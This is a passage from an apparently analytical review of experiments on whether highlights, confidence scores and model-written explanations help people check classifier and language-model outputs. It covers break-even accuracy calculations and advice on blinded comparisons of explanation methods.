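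Highlights alone did not significantly improve accuracy. Adding them to the confidence bars brought a significant gain of 4.5 points, nearly all of it from workers rejecting wrong predictions. The gain took no extra time, since workers spent about 45 seconds per film on every screen. When workers could see confidence, they concentrated their clicks on particular genres instead of spreading them evenly. They may have used the bars to choose which genres to check, and the highlights to see what the classifier had found for those genres.

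Part of the contrast with Bansal and colleagues' results is due to how many mistakes the classifiers made. If the film classifiers had been right 84% of the time and people had responded the same way, the gain would have been about 2.2 points. Confidence was also a weaker baseline here, because it did not improve accuracy by itself.

The remaining difference may come from the kinds of mistakes the classifiers made. For one film wrongly labelled as crime, the strongest highlight was on a sentence introducing a Los Angeles insurance agent. The classifier had presumably reacted to the word "agent", and any reader could see that the sentence had nothing to do with crime. When a review classifier mistakes a negative review for a positive one, it usually highlights real praise, which looks like convincing evidence. Highlights can expose a mistake when the reason for it is silly. Models in 2026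 probably make fewer such mistakes than a linear classifier from 2021, so this benefit may not carry over to them.

Qu and colleagues also report that highlights and confidence helped most on difficult genres. On films labelled as period pieces, accuracy rose from 38.1% with neither feature to 51.9% with both. The pattern was similar for war films, fantasy and mystery, but only period pieces showed a significant difference from other films. Testing 16 genres at the 5% level would produce about one significant result by chance alone.

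### Professional moderators

Professional moderators know their rules by heart, so highlights might help them less than they help crowd workers, who learn a task in minutes. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 experienced moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts, 800 in each of three settings: the post alone, the post with the rule it supposedly broke, and the post with coloured tags on the relevant words. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, one tag would mark "immigrants" as the target and another "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

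Tags saved moderators an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual 18.14 seconds (p < 0.001). Over 1,000 posts, that is about 22 minutes out of five hours. Showing the rule made no difference to speed (0.02 seconds, p = 0.94). The rule identified the supposed violation, so the saving apparently came from seeing which words were at issue and what role each one played. The experiment can't separate the effect of the colour from the effect of the names on the tags.

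Nine moderators became significantly faster with tags, 13 did not change and three became slower. The three who slowed down had all started with the tagged posts, so they may still have been getting used to the material. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the tags. 60% said they had used the tags consistently, and 8% said they had used the rules consistently.

Accuracy did not change significantly, even on harmless posts or on posts with wrong explanations. This is more encouraging than earlier research cited by Calabrese and colleagues, in which wrong explanations changed crowd workers' minds about hate speech. Professionals may be less easily misled because of their experience.

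But the explanations were better than any tool could have supplied at the time. They came from people's annotations, because the best available model had an F1 score of only 0.53. To imitate a good but imperfect model, Calabrese and colleagues used correct tags for 80% of the posts and wrong explanations for 10%, and the other 10% were harmless posts. A moderator who answered "violation" every time would have been right on 90% of the posts. The experiment is good evidence that accurate tags save experts time, but weaker evidence that bad tags do no harm.

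Other changes to the display can affect how serious a post seems. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 80 people act as moderators while software hid the target of a hateful comment, softened its wording or did both. People who saw altered comments rated the hate as less severe, but accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.80 in every group. When a test collects both severity ratings and decisions, the two may not change together.

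### Suggested labels without highlighted words

Most tools in 2026 offer labels from a large language model, often without marking any words in the text. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested such labels in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. The annotators chose which themes applied to excerpts from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccine decisions in New York. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 in a list below the text, while others saw the suggested labels already coloured in the answer form.

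Annotators took longer with suggestions, although the researchers had predicted that suggestions would save time. They took 54 seconds per excerpt without help, 78 with a list from GPT-4 and 66 with coloured labels. Those with suggestions also had to rate their quality, which may account for the extra time. They reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the community, but failed simple comprehension checks about as often as those without suggestions.

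GPT-4's suggestions had a large effect on which labels people chose. Five people labelled each excerpt. In the group without help, only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested were chosen by a majority of the five. With the suggestions on the screen, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the format. Colouring the labels in the form had a particularly strong effect on unanimity, with all five people agreeing on 38% of the suggested labels, compared with 8% in the group without help.

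Showing annotators a model's suggestions can corrupt an evaluation of that model. GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 against labels from unaided people, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The model hadn't improved; the labels had moved towards its answers. The number of excerpts labelled with one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19, which would have changed what a researcher concluded about the community. The task was subjective, and some suggested labels may have been reasonable ones that unaided people had overlooked, but agreement among annotators who saw the same suggestions is no evidence of that.

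Schroeder and colleagues tested suggestions without word highlights, so their results show the effect of suggestions alone. Because that effect was so strong, any test of highlights with a modern model needs a group that sees only the answer.

### Training people to read highlights

If people misuse highlights because they don't understand them, training might help. Lai and colleagues wrote five tutorials on spotting fake hotel reviews. One gave guidelines based on research, for example that genuine reviews say more about rooms and locations. Three showed ten example reviews with highlights, and the fifth combined guidelines with examples. Workers then judged new reviews without highlights and were right about 60% of the time. Only the tutorial with guidelines alone and the one with randomly chosen examples were significantly better than no training. Examples picked by an algorithm to cover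 the most important words were no better than random ones.

Interviews with 16 students suggest why the gains were small. All 12 who had studied examples were confused about why the model treated certain words as signs of deception. Seven memorised words or matched patterns, remembering for instance that "chicago" meant a fake. The model had also classified all ten tutorial examples correctly, so nobody saw what its highlights look like when it is wrong, which matters for catching mistakes.

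Among workers who also saw red and green highlights on the test reviews, 26 of 320 (8.1%) beat the model on their own set of 20 reviews. Lai and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign. But if every worker's true accuracy were 70%, about the average for these groups, and their mistakes were unrelated to the model's, roughly 7% would beat a model that is 86% accurate by luck on so few reviews.

Workers did better with highlights from the less accurate model, a linear classifier (86.3% accurate), than with highlights from BERT (90.9%). This was true both for workers who had received training and for those who had not.

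*Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) also reports that people improved on the hotel task after a tutorial. They answered the same ten questions before the tutorial, after it, and again with explanations on the screen, so some of the improvement could have come from repetition. A better test would use new reviews, add a group that practises without explanations, and include some practice reviews that the model gets wrong.

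### Making people decide first

Another remedy is to hide the model's answer until people have made their own decision. Bansal and colleagues suspected that their display encouraged people to rely on the model, because its answer and highlights appeared on top of the review before anyone had read it. On the law questions, where the advice was in a separate panel, people more often solved the problem first and then used the model to check their answer. Bansal and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people gave an initial answer and updated it after seeing the model's. Their decisions improved, but the model alone would still have done better.

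Deciding first is one of several cognitive forcing functions, design features that make people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that these features reduced overreliance significantly compared with showing explanations alone. They mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, and there was a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and worsen performance.

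Gentler measures have had partial success. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence helped people follow right advice and resist wrong advice, and reflective questions made them examine its suggestions more critically. But people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed Lai and Tan's hotel data and concluded that stating the model's accuracy did more than a heatmap to help people judge when to rely on the model. The statement never changed, so any benefit must have come from people weighing the model's accuracy against their own certainty.

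Making people decide first also loses much of the time that highlights save, because a labeller who has already read the whole text carefully has little left to skim. Carton and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues both raise this problem. A project could limit the extra work by asking for an independent decision only when the model's confidence is low. In the beer and book experiments, people would then have decided first on half of the reviews, including seven of the eight that the model got wrong. For the eighth, they would have seen the model's wrong answer first, with high confidence and a one-sided highlight.

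## Testing highlights for checking text written by a language model

Rejecting a classifier's wrong answer on a two-label task leaves only the right one, but rejecting an answer written by a language model doesn't identify which part is wrong. If the answer contains six claims and five are true, for example, the reader has to find the false one, usually by comparing the text with a source. The answer often includes the model's reasoning too, so people read an argument for the conclusion even when nothing is highlighted.

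Highlights can help readers check a model's text in two ways. Suppose a model summarises a lease as "the rent is 900 euros a month and the notice period is 30 days". An evidence highlight would colour "900 euros" in both the summary and the lease, so the reader can see where the figure came from. A doubt highlight would colour "30 days" if the model had given that wording a low probability, or if another program had flagged a possible error.

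Evidence highlights encourage people to accept a claim, so they do harm when they make a wrong answer look well supported. A test of them needs to include wrong answers with convincing highlights. Doubt highlights encourage people to question a claim. They do harm when they mark words that are correct, or when they miss an error and the unmarked text looks safe, so a test of them needs to include errors that the highlights miss. If a tool uses both kinds, each needs its own test, because their effects on acceptance could cancel out.

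### Tagging the facts an answer uses

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), short for highlighted chain of thought, is the most direct test of evidence highlights. A chain of thought is a solution that the model writes out step by step. In the highlighted version, the model first repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then writes its solution with matching tags wherever it uses one of those facts. Software turns the tags into colours, so a reader can trace a number in the solution back to the question. The model learns this format from eight worked examples in the prompt. When preparing examples, the researchers tagged a phrase only if the question couldn't be answered without it.

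Asking for tags also changes what the model writes. It made five models from 2024, including GPT-4o, 2 to 3 points more accurate on average on most groups of tasks. Nguyen and colleagues excluded this benefit from their experiment with people by giving both groups of participants the same words to read. They took 120 responses written with tags and deleted the tags to make 120 plain versions, for 240 cases in all.

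Sixty of the responses answered arithmetic problems and 60 answered questions about a passage. Half of each set were correct and half were wrong. Sixty-three undergraduate and graduate students each judged ten responses as correct or incorrect, and each student saw only one of the two formats. They had two minutes per response and could not use scratch paper or outside sources.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
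|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 47.26 s | 62.38 s |
| Accuracy when the model was right | 84.48% | 78.82% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 54.83% | 72.21% |

Highlights saved about 15 seconds per response, or 24%. They also made people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct. Highlights beside a classifier's prediction have sometimes had the same effect.

The loss on wrong answers is better established than the gain on correct ones. If the spreads that Nguyen and colleagues report are standard deviations across participants, and the groups were about equal in size, the loss of 17.4 points is about 2.6 times its standard error, while the gain of 5.7 points is smaller than its standard error.

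When a participant ran out of time, the researchers recorded a judgement of "incorrect", which counts as a mistake if the model was right and as a success if it was wrong. People without highlights were slower and probably ran out of time more often, so this rule alone could produce the pattern in the table. If timeouts were 11 percentage points more common without highlights, and those people would otherwise have guessed with an even chance of being right, correcting for the rule would remove the gain on correct answers but leave about 12 points of the loss on wrong answers. A tester should report timeouts as a separate outcome.

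People accepted some wrong answers whose errors the highlights could not reveal. One question asked how many field goals a kicker made in the fourth quarter. The passage mentioned three, but the model tagged only two and answered "two". In another question, a festival cost 420, a youth club would pay a fifth of it and the organiser had 90. The model tagged the facts correctly but did not subtract the club's share, so it answered 330 instead of 246. Highlights like these show that a number came from the question, which helps people spot invented facts, but they don't show whether the model used every relevant fact or reasoned correctly.

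### How often the model must be right

Whether these highlights raise overall accuracy depends on the share of answers that are correct, *m*. They add 5.66 points on correct answers and cost 17.38 points on wrong ones, so they break even when

$$5.66\,m = 17.38\,(1-m), \qquad m = \frac{17.38}{5.66+17.38} = 0.754$$

Highlights raise overall accuracy when more than about 75% of the model's answers are correct, and lower it when fewer are. This calculation assumes that people behave the same way at any error rate, but the experiment only tested them with half of the answers wrong. People who rarely see a wrong answer may check less carefully, with or without highlights.

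Passing the break-even point is still a weak recommendation, as a comparison with accepting every answer unread makes clear:

| Correct answers | Accuracy with highlights | Accuracy without | Accuracy if people accept everything | Wrong answers missed per 1,000, with / without highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.7% | 75.5% | 50% | 226 / 139 |
| 77% | 77.7% | 77.3% | 77% | 104 / 64 |
| 80% | 78.6% | 77.5% | 80% | 90 / 56 |
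| 95% | 83.0% | 78.5% | 95% | 23 / 14 |

When the model is right more than 78% of the time, accepting every answer is better than checking with highlights. Highlights are the best of the three options only when the model is right about 75% to 78% of the time. With a good model, overall accuracy rises because people wrongly reject fewer correct answers, but they could also avoid those mistakes by not checking.

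Most organisations pay for checking because a missed error costs more than a needless second look. If a missed error is *c* times as costly as a wrongly rejected answer, the break-even point becomes

$$m = \frac{17.38\,c}{5.66 + 17.38\,c}$$

For *c* = 5 it is 94%, and for *c* = 10 it is 97%. The time saved could still justify highlights below those percentages, but only if someone has quantified the harm from the extra errors.

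Nguyen and colleagues used the same weighting to estimate how accurately people would check answers to their benchmark questions, and found an average improvement of 3.33 points. That figure includes the increase in the model's own accuracy from tagging. On a set of spatial reasoning questions, where the models were right between 47% and 72% of the time, people's estimated accuracy fell for all five models.

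### Explanations compared with source text

Model-written explanations show a similar trade-off. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowd workers each judge whether 20 claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. Each worker saw the claims in one of five conditions, including alone, with ten Wikipedia paragraphs, or with an explanation GPT-3.5 wrote from those paragraphs. The paragraphs had keywords highlighted, but no group saw them without the highlights.

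Workers scored 59% with the claim alone, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. Reading the explanation took 1.01 minutes per claim, compared with 2.53 minutes for the paragraphs. The explanation saved time without lowering the overall score, but it lowered scores when it was wrong. It was right for 78% of the claims, and on those workers scored 87% with it and 79% with the paragraphs. On the claims where it was wrong, they scored 35% with it, 54% with the paragraphs and 49% with the claim alone.

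Showing workers the explanation and the paragraphs together did not solve the problem. They took 2.7 minutes per claim and scored 43% when the explanation was wrong. Si and colleagues also showed workers one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false. This raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the ordinary explanation was right.

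Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested a similar choice on data extraction. A model had filled in five fields, such as the study's location and main finding, for each of three articles about threatened animals. The researchers made 30% of the answers wrong on purpose. They gave 162 people one of three aids: the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or a model's explanation without the article.

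| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.08), but people with explanations were significantly worse at detecting wrong answers. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the identity for two-label tasks implies that people accepted about 26% of the wrong ones with the full article, 19% with the paragraphs and 60% with the explanation. Nearly all of the harm from explanations occurred on answers that summarised or listed several things. For simple answers, such as a place name, the type of aid made no significant difference to accuracy.

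The explanations were probably more misleading than they had to be, because Irons and colleagues prompted the model to justify each answer but told participants that a different AI would check it. In some explanations, the model still wrote that the answer was wrong. A model asked to look for errors would probably have pointed out more of them, particularly a 2026 model much stronger than the small one used here.

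The same break-even calculation works for each of these comparisons. The figures from the 2026 experiment are estimates.

| Aid | Compared with | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted solution | Same solution, plain | 84% / 79% | 55% / 72% | 75% |
| Explanation (2023) | Ten paragraphs | 87% / 79% | 35% / 54% | 70% |
| Explanation (2026) | Three paragraphs | 98% / 84% | 40% / 81% | 74% |
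| Explanation (2026) | Full article | 98% / 91% | 40% / 74% | 82% |

The tasks and models differ, so the similar break-even points may be a coincidence. But in all four comparisons, the faster aid helped people accept right answers and made them miss more wrong ones. Retrieved paragraphs avoided most of this harm because they supplied evidence without a verdict. A tool that highlights passages in the original document is more like retrieved paragraphs than a written explanation, as long as the passages can contradict the answer as well as support it.

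### When people have nothing to check against

Sometimes a reader has no source to check against and knows too little to work out the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied this situation using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants were high school graduates who knew some physics, chemistry and mathematics but usually could not solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and four of the answers were wrong. The study had five conditions, with 25 people in each.

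| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest when people saw the answer alone, at 47.3%, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other conditions. So compared with the answer alone, the figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments increase false trust. The share of wrong answers that people accepted was about the same with the full reasoning as with the answer alone, and only four percentage points higher with the one-sided argument. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so differences of this size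 could easily be chance.

People did best with the arguments for and against, accepting more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone. The reduction in accepted wrong answers is only about as large as its standard error, but it agrees with what Si and colleagues found in 2023. The closest equivalent for highlights is the two-colour display that Bansal and colleagues tried on reviews. It was not significantly better than one colour.

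Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which explanations helped. They judged 56% of the model's answers correctly when they found its reasoning helpful, and 67% when they found it unhelpful. When they found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), cited by Palod and colleagues, found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

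In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) gave 26 researchers an interface that matched each claim in a model's answer to evidence in scientific papers. It also marked unsupported claims and listed claims from the papers that the answer had left out, which the tags in the field-goal example could not do. The researchers trusted the model less with this interface than with ordinary citations, but when they edited text the model had written, they kept about as much of it. Several found the display cluttered.

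### Marking words the model was unsure of

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and many doubt highlights are based on these probabilities. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, averaged the log probabilities of the tokens in each word and converted the result into an uncertainty score:

$$u = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_j\right)$$

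Here *k* is the number of tokens in the word and *p*<sub>j</sub> is the probability of token *j*. A word made of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.29. Darker red meant a higher score.

The score measures uncertainty about wording, which is only loosely related to truth. If a model could equally well write "large" or "big", it gives each word a low probability, although both may be true. The model may also be nearly certain of a false date it has learned, and that date is then not highlighted.

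In the experiment, 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was wrong on four of them. They could follow links or search the web. Agreement with the model rose from 67.4% without red highlights to 73.0% with them, although the highlights were meant to make people more cautious. Acceptance rose by about 6 percentage points for both right and wrong answers. Accuracy was 64.8% with the highlights and 65.7% without them, and decision time did not change significantly.

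This probably happened because unmarked text looked safe to readers, as in the toxicity experiment. Villavicencio and colleagues note that models are often overconfident when they are wrong, so a wrong answer might have little red highlighting.

Another group saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own uncertainty score. These people followed links on 32% of questions, versus 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and they searched the web less. They seem to have relied on the scores instead of checking. Testers should log whether people open sources, because measuring only accuracy and agreement would have missed this difference.

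Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, also found little benefit. They had 400 people answer two law school admission questions and estimate the number of beans or sweets in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. Of three ways to discourage overreliance, highlighting uncertain words changed reliance the least, and it worsened people's impressions of the advice. A standing warning that the model could be wrong did better on the law questions. It makes sense that highlighting would be less useful for reasoning tasks, where the mistake may lie in a step between two sentences and no single word is doubtful.

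The best result for doubt highlights comes from a study of car shopping. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), people used a search tool based on a language model to choose between two cars by the ratio of cargo space to length. In the first experiment, the tool often gave one car's cargo space with the seats up instead of down, and people relied on the wrong figure. In the second, the tool coloured parts of its answers according to the model's confidence. People noticed wrong information substantially more often and made better decisions, while most other measures stayed the same.

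The task suited doubt highlights unusually well. The answer depended on a few figures, colour could mark the specific text that was wrong, and people could search again to check it. Doubt highlights are more likely to help when a task meets all three conditions.

### Professional translators and suspected errors

Translators who correct machine translations do this kind of checking for a living. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied 42 professionals. Twenty-four did the main editing task, half on English-to-Italian translations and half on English-to-Dutch. The others prepared one set of highlights or rated the finished translations. The texts were social media posts and biomedical abstracts, translated by NLLB, an open model.

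Three translators in each language worked without highlights, and three worked with each of these kinds:

- **Human:** words that at least two of three other translators had changed.
- **Trained:** words flagged by a model trained on errors marked by people.
- **Uncertainty:** words whose probability varied most when the translation model ran ten times with parts of it randomly switched off.

None of the highlights made translators consistently faster, and speed depended much more on the translator than on the highlights. Sarti and colleagues compared each translator's speed with highlights to their speed in a later task without them. On biomedical texts, two thirds of translators were slower with highlights, and some took twice as long. On social media posts, two thirds were faster, by up to three times. This may be because a highlighted medical term can require a search, while a clumsy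 phrase in a post takes seconds to fix.

The highlights changed how much people edited, but in opposite directions:

| Highlights | Share of text edited, Italian | Share of text edited, Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 14% |
| Human | 12% | 10% |
| Trained | 16% | 9% |
| Uncertainty | 13% | 11% |

Sarti and colleagues suggest that culture may be part of the reason. Each figure in the first row comes from only three people, so a simpler possibility is that the three Italians happened to edit very little.

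People may change a word just because it is coloured, so more editing doesn't prove that the highlights found real problems. To check, the researchers compared each set of highlights with the edits of translators who had seen none. In Italian, these translators had changed 18% of the text under the human highlights, 14% under the trained ones and 11% under the uncertainty ones, compared with 6% under random highlights. The highlights therefore marked text that was more likely to have problems. But translators who could see them changed 25% to 37% of the highlighted text, so they probably made some of those edits because of the colour. Any tester with an unaided group can make this comparison without collecting more data.

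Ratings of overall quality differed little between conditions. The clearest benefit was on 13 serious errors the researchers had planted, such as reversed numbers and added negations. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these than translators without, which is at most two or three errors per person. Most of them nevertheless said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and several found the colours distracting. Even the human highlights, which represent the best any tool could do, were unpopular.

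The uncertainty method highlighted all 13 planted errors in both languages, while the other methods missed some. Coverage matters because people may read unmarked text less carefully. Let *q*<sub>0</sub> be the share of errors people catch without highlights, *q*<sub>marked</sub> the share they catch when an error is highlighted, and *q*<sub>unmarked</sub> the share they catch when the highlights miss it. If the highlights cover a share *r* of all errors, people catch more errors overall only when

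$$r > \frac{q_0 - q_{\text{unmarked}}}{q_{\text{marked}} - q_{\text{unmarked}}}$$

In an invented example, people catch 60% of errors without highlights. With highlights, they catch 85% of the highlighted errors and 45% of the others. The tool then has to highlight more than 37.5% of errors for people to catch more with it than without it. To measure these rates, an experimenter can plant errors both inside and outside the highlights and give the same text to a group without highlights. The experimenter should also count the correct words that people change, since a tool that highlighted everything would cover every error.

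## Comparing explanation methods without telling people which is which

Anyone testing highlights has to choose a method to make them, and the methods often disagree. In *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) applied seven methods to the same classifier and the same 100 film reviews, then compared the 40 words that each method scored highest. LIME and integrated gradients shared only 30% of those words. The older methods are worth comparing because people still use them. Of 15 specialists interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), eight mentioned SHAP-based methods, seven LIME and six gradient methods.

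In a blinded comparison, participants don't know which method produced which highlights, so their expectations about the methods are less likely to affect the results. Otherwise, someone who has heard that SHAP is based on game theory may take its highlights more seriously, and someone who knows which method the researchers invented may want it to do best.

Raters score material for the experiment, for instance by grading highlights as good or bad. If they know which method produced a borderline highlight, they can grade it as good because they favour that method. Analysts decide which participants to exclude and which statistical tests to run. Without blinding, they may keep looking for problems in the data until the method they favour is ahead, and then stop.

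### Setting up the comparison

A blinded comparison needs little extra equipment, but the experimenter has to prepare it before anyone sees a text:

1. Choose the texts first, and include some that the model got wrong. Every method then explains the same model's output on the same texts.
2. Highlight the same number of words for every method, in the same colour, so that the colours don't leak the model's answer for one method only.
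3. Replace the method names with codes everywhere a participant might look, including file names and web addresses. A colleague who takes no part in the sessions or the analysis keeps the key.
4. Assign methods to participants or texts at random, and never show anyone the same text twice.
5. Include random highlights, which control for the effect of seeing any colour, and a condition with no highlights.
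6. Write the exclusion rules and the analysis using only the codes, and open the key last.

An experimenter can also measure how much labels affect people's judgments. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 556 people judged which of two versions of a story better matched a given style. About a third weren't told who or what had written each version, a third saw correct labels and a third saw false ones. A similar test of highlights could show LIME's output unlabelled to one group, labelled "LIME" to another and labelled "SHAP" to a third. Any difference between the groups would come from the label, because the highlights would be identical.

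### What people can still recognise

Even when the methods' names are hidden, participants can often tell that the control's highlights are random. A participant who sees "of" and "the" in colour may stop paying attention to the highlights altogether. The real methods then do better than the control partly because participants have recognised it as random.

Another control is to make real highlights gradually worse. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) had crowd workers guess how a classifier had labelled film reviews, with ten words highlighted in each. (This is a different Nguyen from the one who tested highlighted chains of thought.) In some versions, random words replaced two, four, six or eight of the ten. Pooled over all the reviews, correct guesses fell from 86% with the original highlights to 80%, 76%, 74% and 65%,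 and to 53% when all ten words were random. Two wrong words out of ten are hard to spot, yet they lowered accuracy by about 6 points, so the test could detect fairly small differences in quality.

Real methods have recognisable styles too. According to *LIME-LLM* (2026), gradient methods pick out single words, while methods that use a language model to rewrite parts of the text tend to mark whole phrases. A data scientist who works with these tools could probably tell them apart without labels.

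The style of the highlights also affects people who have never heard of the methods. In one of Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's tasks, people saw highlights from two models and chose the more reasonable model. When the explanations seemed about equally sensible, people preferred the one with more highlighted fragments. Some also said they marked down oddly placed highlights, such as one that ran from the end of a sentence about a "greedy algorithm" into the start of the next.

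Whether people see highlighted words or phrases can matter more than which method chose them. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had people guess the subject of a scientific abstract from three fragments. On their scale from −1 to 1, random phrases of two to four words scored 0.29. Single words chosen by DeepLIFT or layer-wise relevance propagation, which both trace a network's output back to its input, scored 0.26. Comparing one method's phrases with another's single words may therefore mostly measure the advantage of phrases.

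If every method had to highlight single words, participants couldn't tell methods apart by whether they highlight words or phrases, but some methods would be tested in a form that nobody uses. To choose a finished tool, testers should keep each method's normal display and compare its phrases with random phrases or its words with random words. Researchers who want to know which method's scores are better should make the displays as similar as possible. In both cases, asking participants at the end which highlights they thought were random is a useful check, because guesses much better than chance mean the blinding has partly failed.

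### Attention, LIME, SHAP and random colours

Bhan and colleagues compared explanation methods by changing the method from one text to the next. They wanted to test their own method, CLS-A, which uses attention weights from the last layer of a DistilBERT classifier. The weights come from a special marker at the start of the text, whose final representation the classifier uses to choose a label.

The participants were 100 employees of one data science consulting firm, where most of the researchers also worked. Each labelled 100 texts in a quiet room by pressing one of two keys. Half of them judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The others sorted films by genre, choosing either between horror and comedy or between action and drama. For each text, the software chose at random between CLS-A, LIME, SHAP and random scores, and coloured the words in shades of blue to match the scores.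 Each participant therefore saw about 25 texts with each type of score.

| Task | | CLS-A | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Time | 10.52 s | 10.83 s | 10.74 s | 11.21 s |
| | Accuracy | 96.1% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| First genre task | Time | 9.13 s | 8.72 s | 8.74 s | 8.79 s |
| | Accuracy | 80.9% | 79.1% | 80.4% | 79.9% |
| Second genre task | Time | 10.85 s | 11.25 s | 11.66 s | 12.28 s |
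| | Accuracy | 85.9% | 84.9% | 80.0% | 83.0% |

(The paper is inconsistent about which pair of genres belonged to which task. It also gives two sets of participant numbers: 50, 25 and 25 in the description of the method, and twice as many in the results. Only the smaller numbers add up to 100.)

With CLS-A, people were 6% faster than with random colours on film reviews and 12% faster on the second genre task. After Bhan and colleagues adjusted for text length and other factors, people were significantly faster with all three real methods than with random colours on these two tasks. They were not faster with any of the three on the first genre task, where CLS-A had the slowest average. The statistical tests were one-tailed, so they could detect a speed-up over random colours but not a slowdown.

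Bhan and colleagues also conclude that CLS-A improved accuracy significantly, but the significance tests they describe compare times, not accuracy. If we use the smaller participant numbers and treat every answer as independent, CLS-A's lead in accuracy over random colours was less than 1.5 standard errors on each task. The largest accuracy gap was 5.9 points, or nearly three standard errors, between CLS-A and SHAP on the second genre task. With so many possible pairs to compare, one gap of that size is only weak evidence that SHAP is worse.

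Blinding was especially useful because the participants were colleagues of the researchers and may have wanted the experiment to succeed. They could hardly favour CLS-A without knowing which texts it had coloured. The people judging film reviews received no information about the colours. The random colours may still have been recognisable. The random method gave every word a random score, whereas the LIME and SHAP displays left words with negative scores uncoloured, so the random texts probably looked more cluttered.

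The lack of a condition without highlights is therefore a serious gap, because the real methods may have made people faster or the random colours may have slowed them down. Schmidt and Biessmann's separate run with books suggests that slowing is possible. Random highlights there lowered workers' information rate, which combines speed and accuracy, by 4.5% compared with no highlights. If random colours slowed Bhan and colleagues' participants by a similar amount, that would account for most of the 6% advantage on film reviews.

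The participants also had less to gain from highlights than workers who skim. The film reviews were 32 to 50 words long, and 10 or 11 seconds is about long enough to read one in full. Accuracy was above 95% even with random colours, which left almost no room for improvement.

The experiment used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. Anyone who followed the highlights to the model's label was therefore right, so a method could not score worse for being too persuasive. The results can rank the four kinds of colouring for speed on easy cases, but they can't show whether highlights help people or make them repeat the model's mistakes.

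### Guessing what the model said

Nguyen set people a different task and included texts that the model, a small neural network, had misclassified. Crowd workers read a text with 10 or 20 highlighted words and guessed which label the network had given it, even when that label was wrong. The texts were film reviews and posts from newsgroups on atheism and Christianity. Workers made 15,300 guesses in total.

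The highlights came from LIME, from a gradient method, from random choice, or from omission, which deletes one word at a time and measures the change in the output. Nguyen ran LIME once with 500 altered copies of each text and once with 5,000. Nguyen also scored each method automatically by deleting words, starting with the highest-scored, until the network's prediction changed, which should take fewer deletions with a better method.

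| Highlights | Reviews: words deleted | Reviews: correct guesses | Posts: words deleted | Posts: correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6.4% | 85.1% | 22.3% | 79.0% |
| Omission | 6.4% | 86.8% | 26.6% | 74.4% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 6.6% | 85.1% | 25.9% | 76.1% |
| LIME, 500 copies | 19.7% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 74.0% |
| Random | 68.4% | 52.2% | 88.8% | 61.6% |

On average, the automatic score and the workers ranked the methods almost identically, but they agreed much less on individual texts. The correlations, which Nguyen calls moderate, were never larger than 0.37, and for one group of posts they had the opposite sign from the one expected. The automatic score could show that LIME needs more than 500 copies, but it was a weak predictor of whether people would understand a particular explanation.

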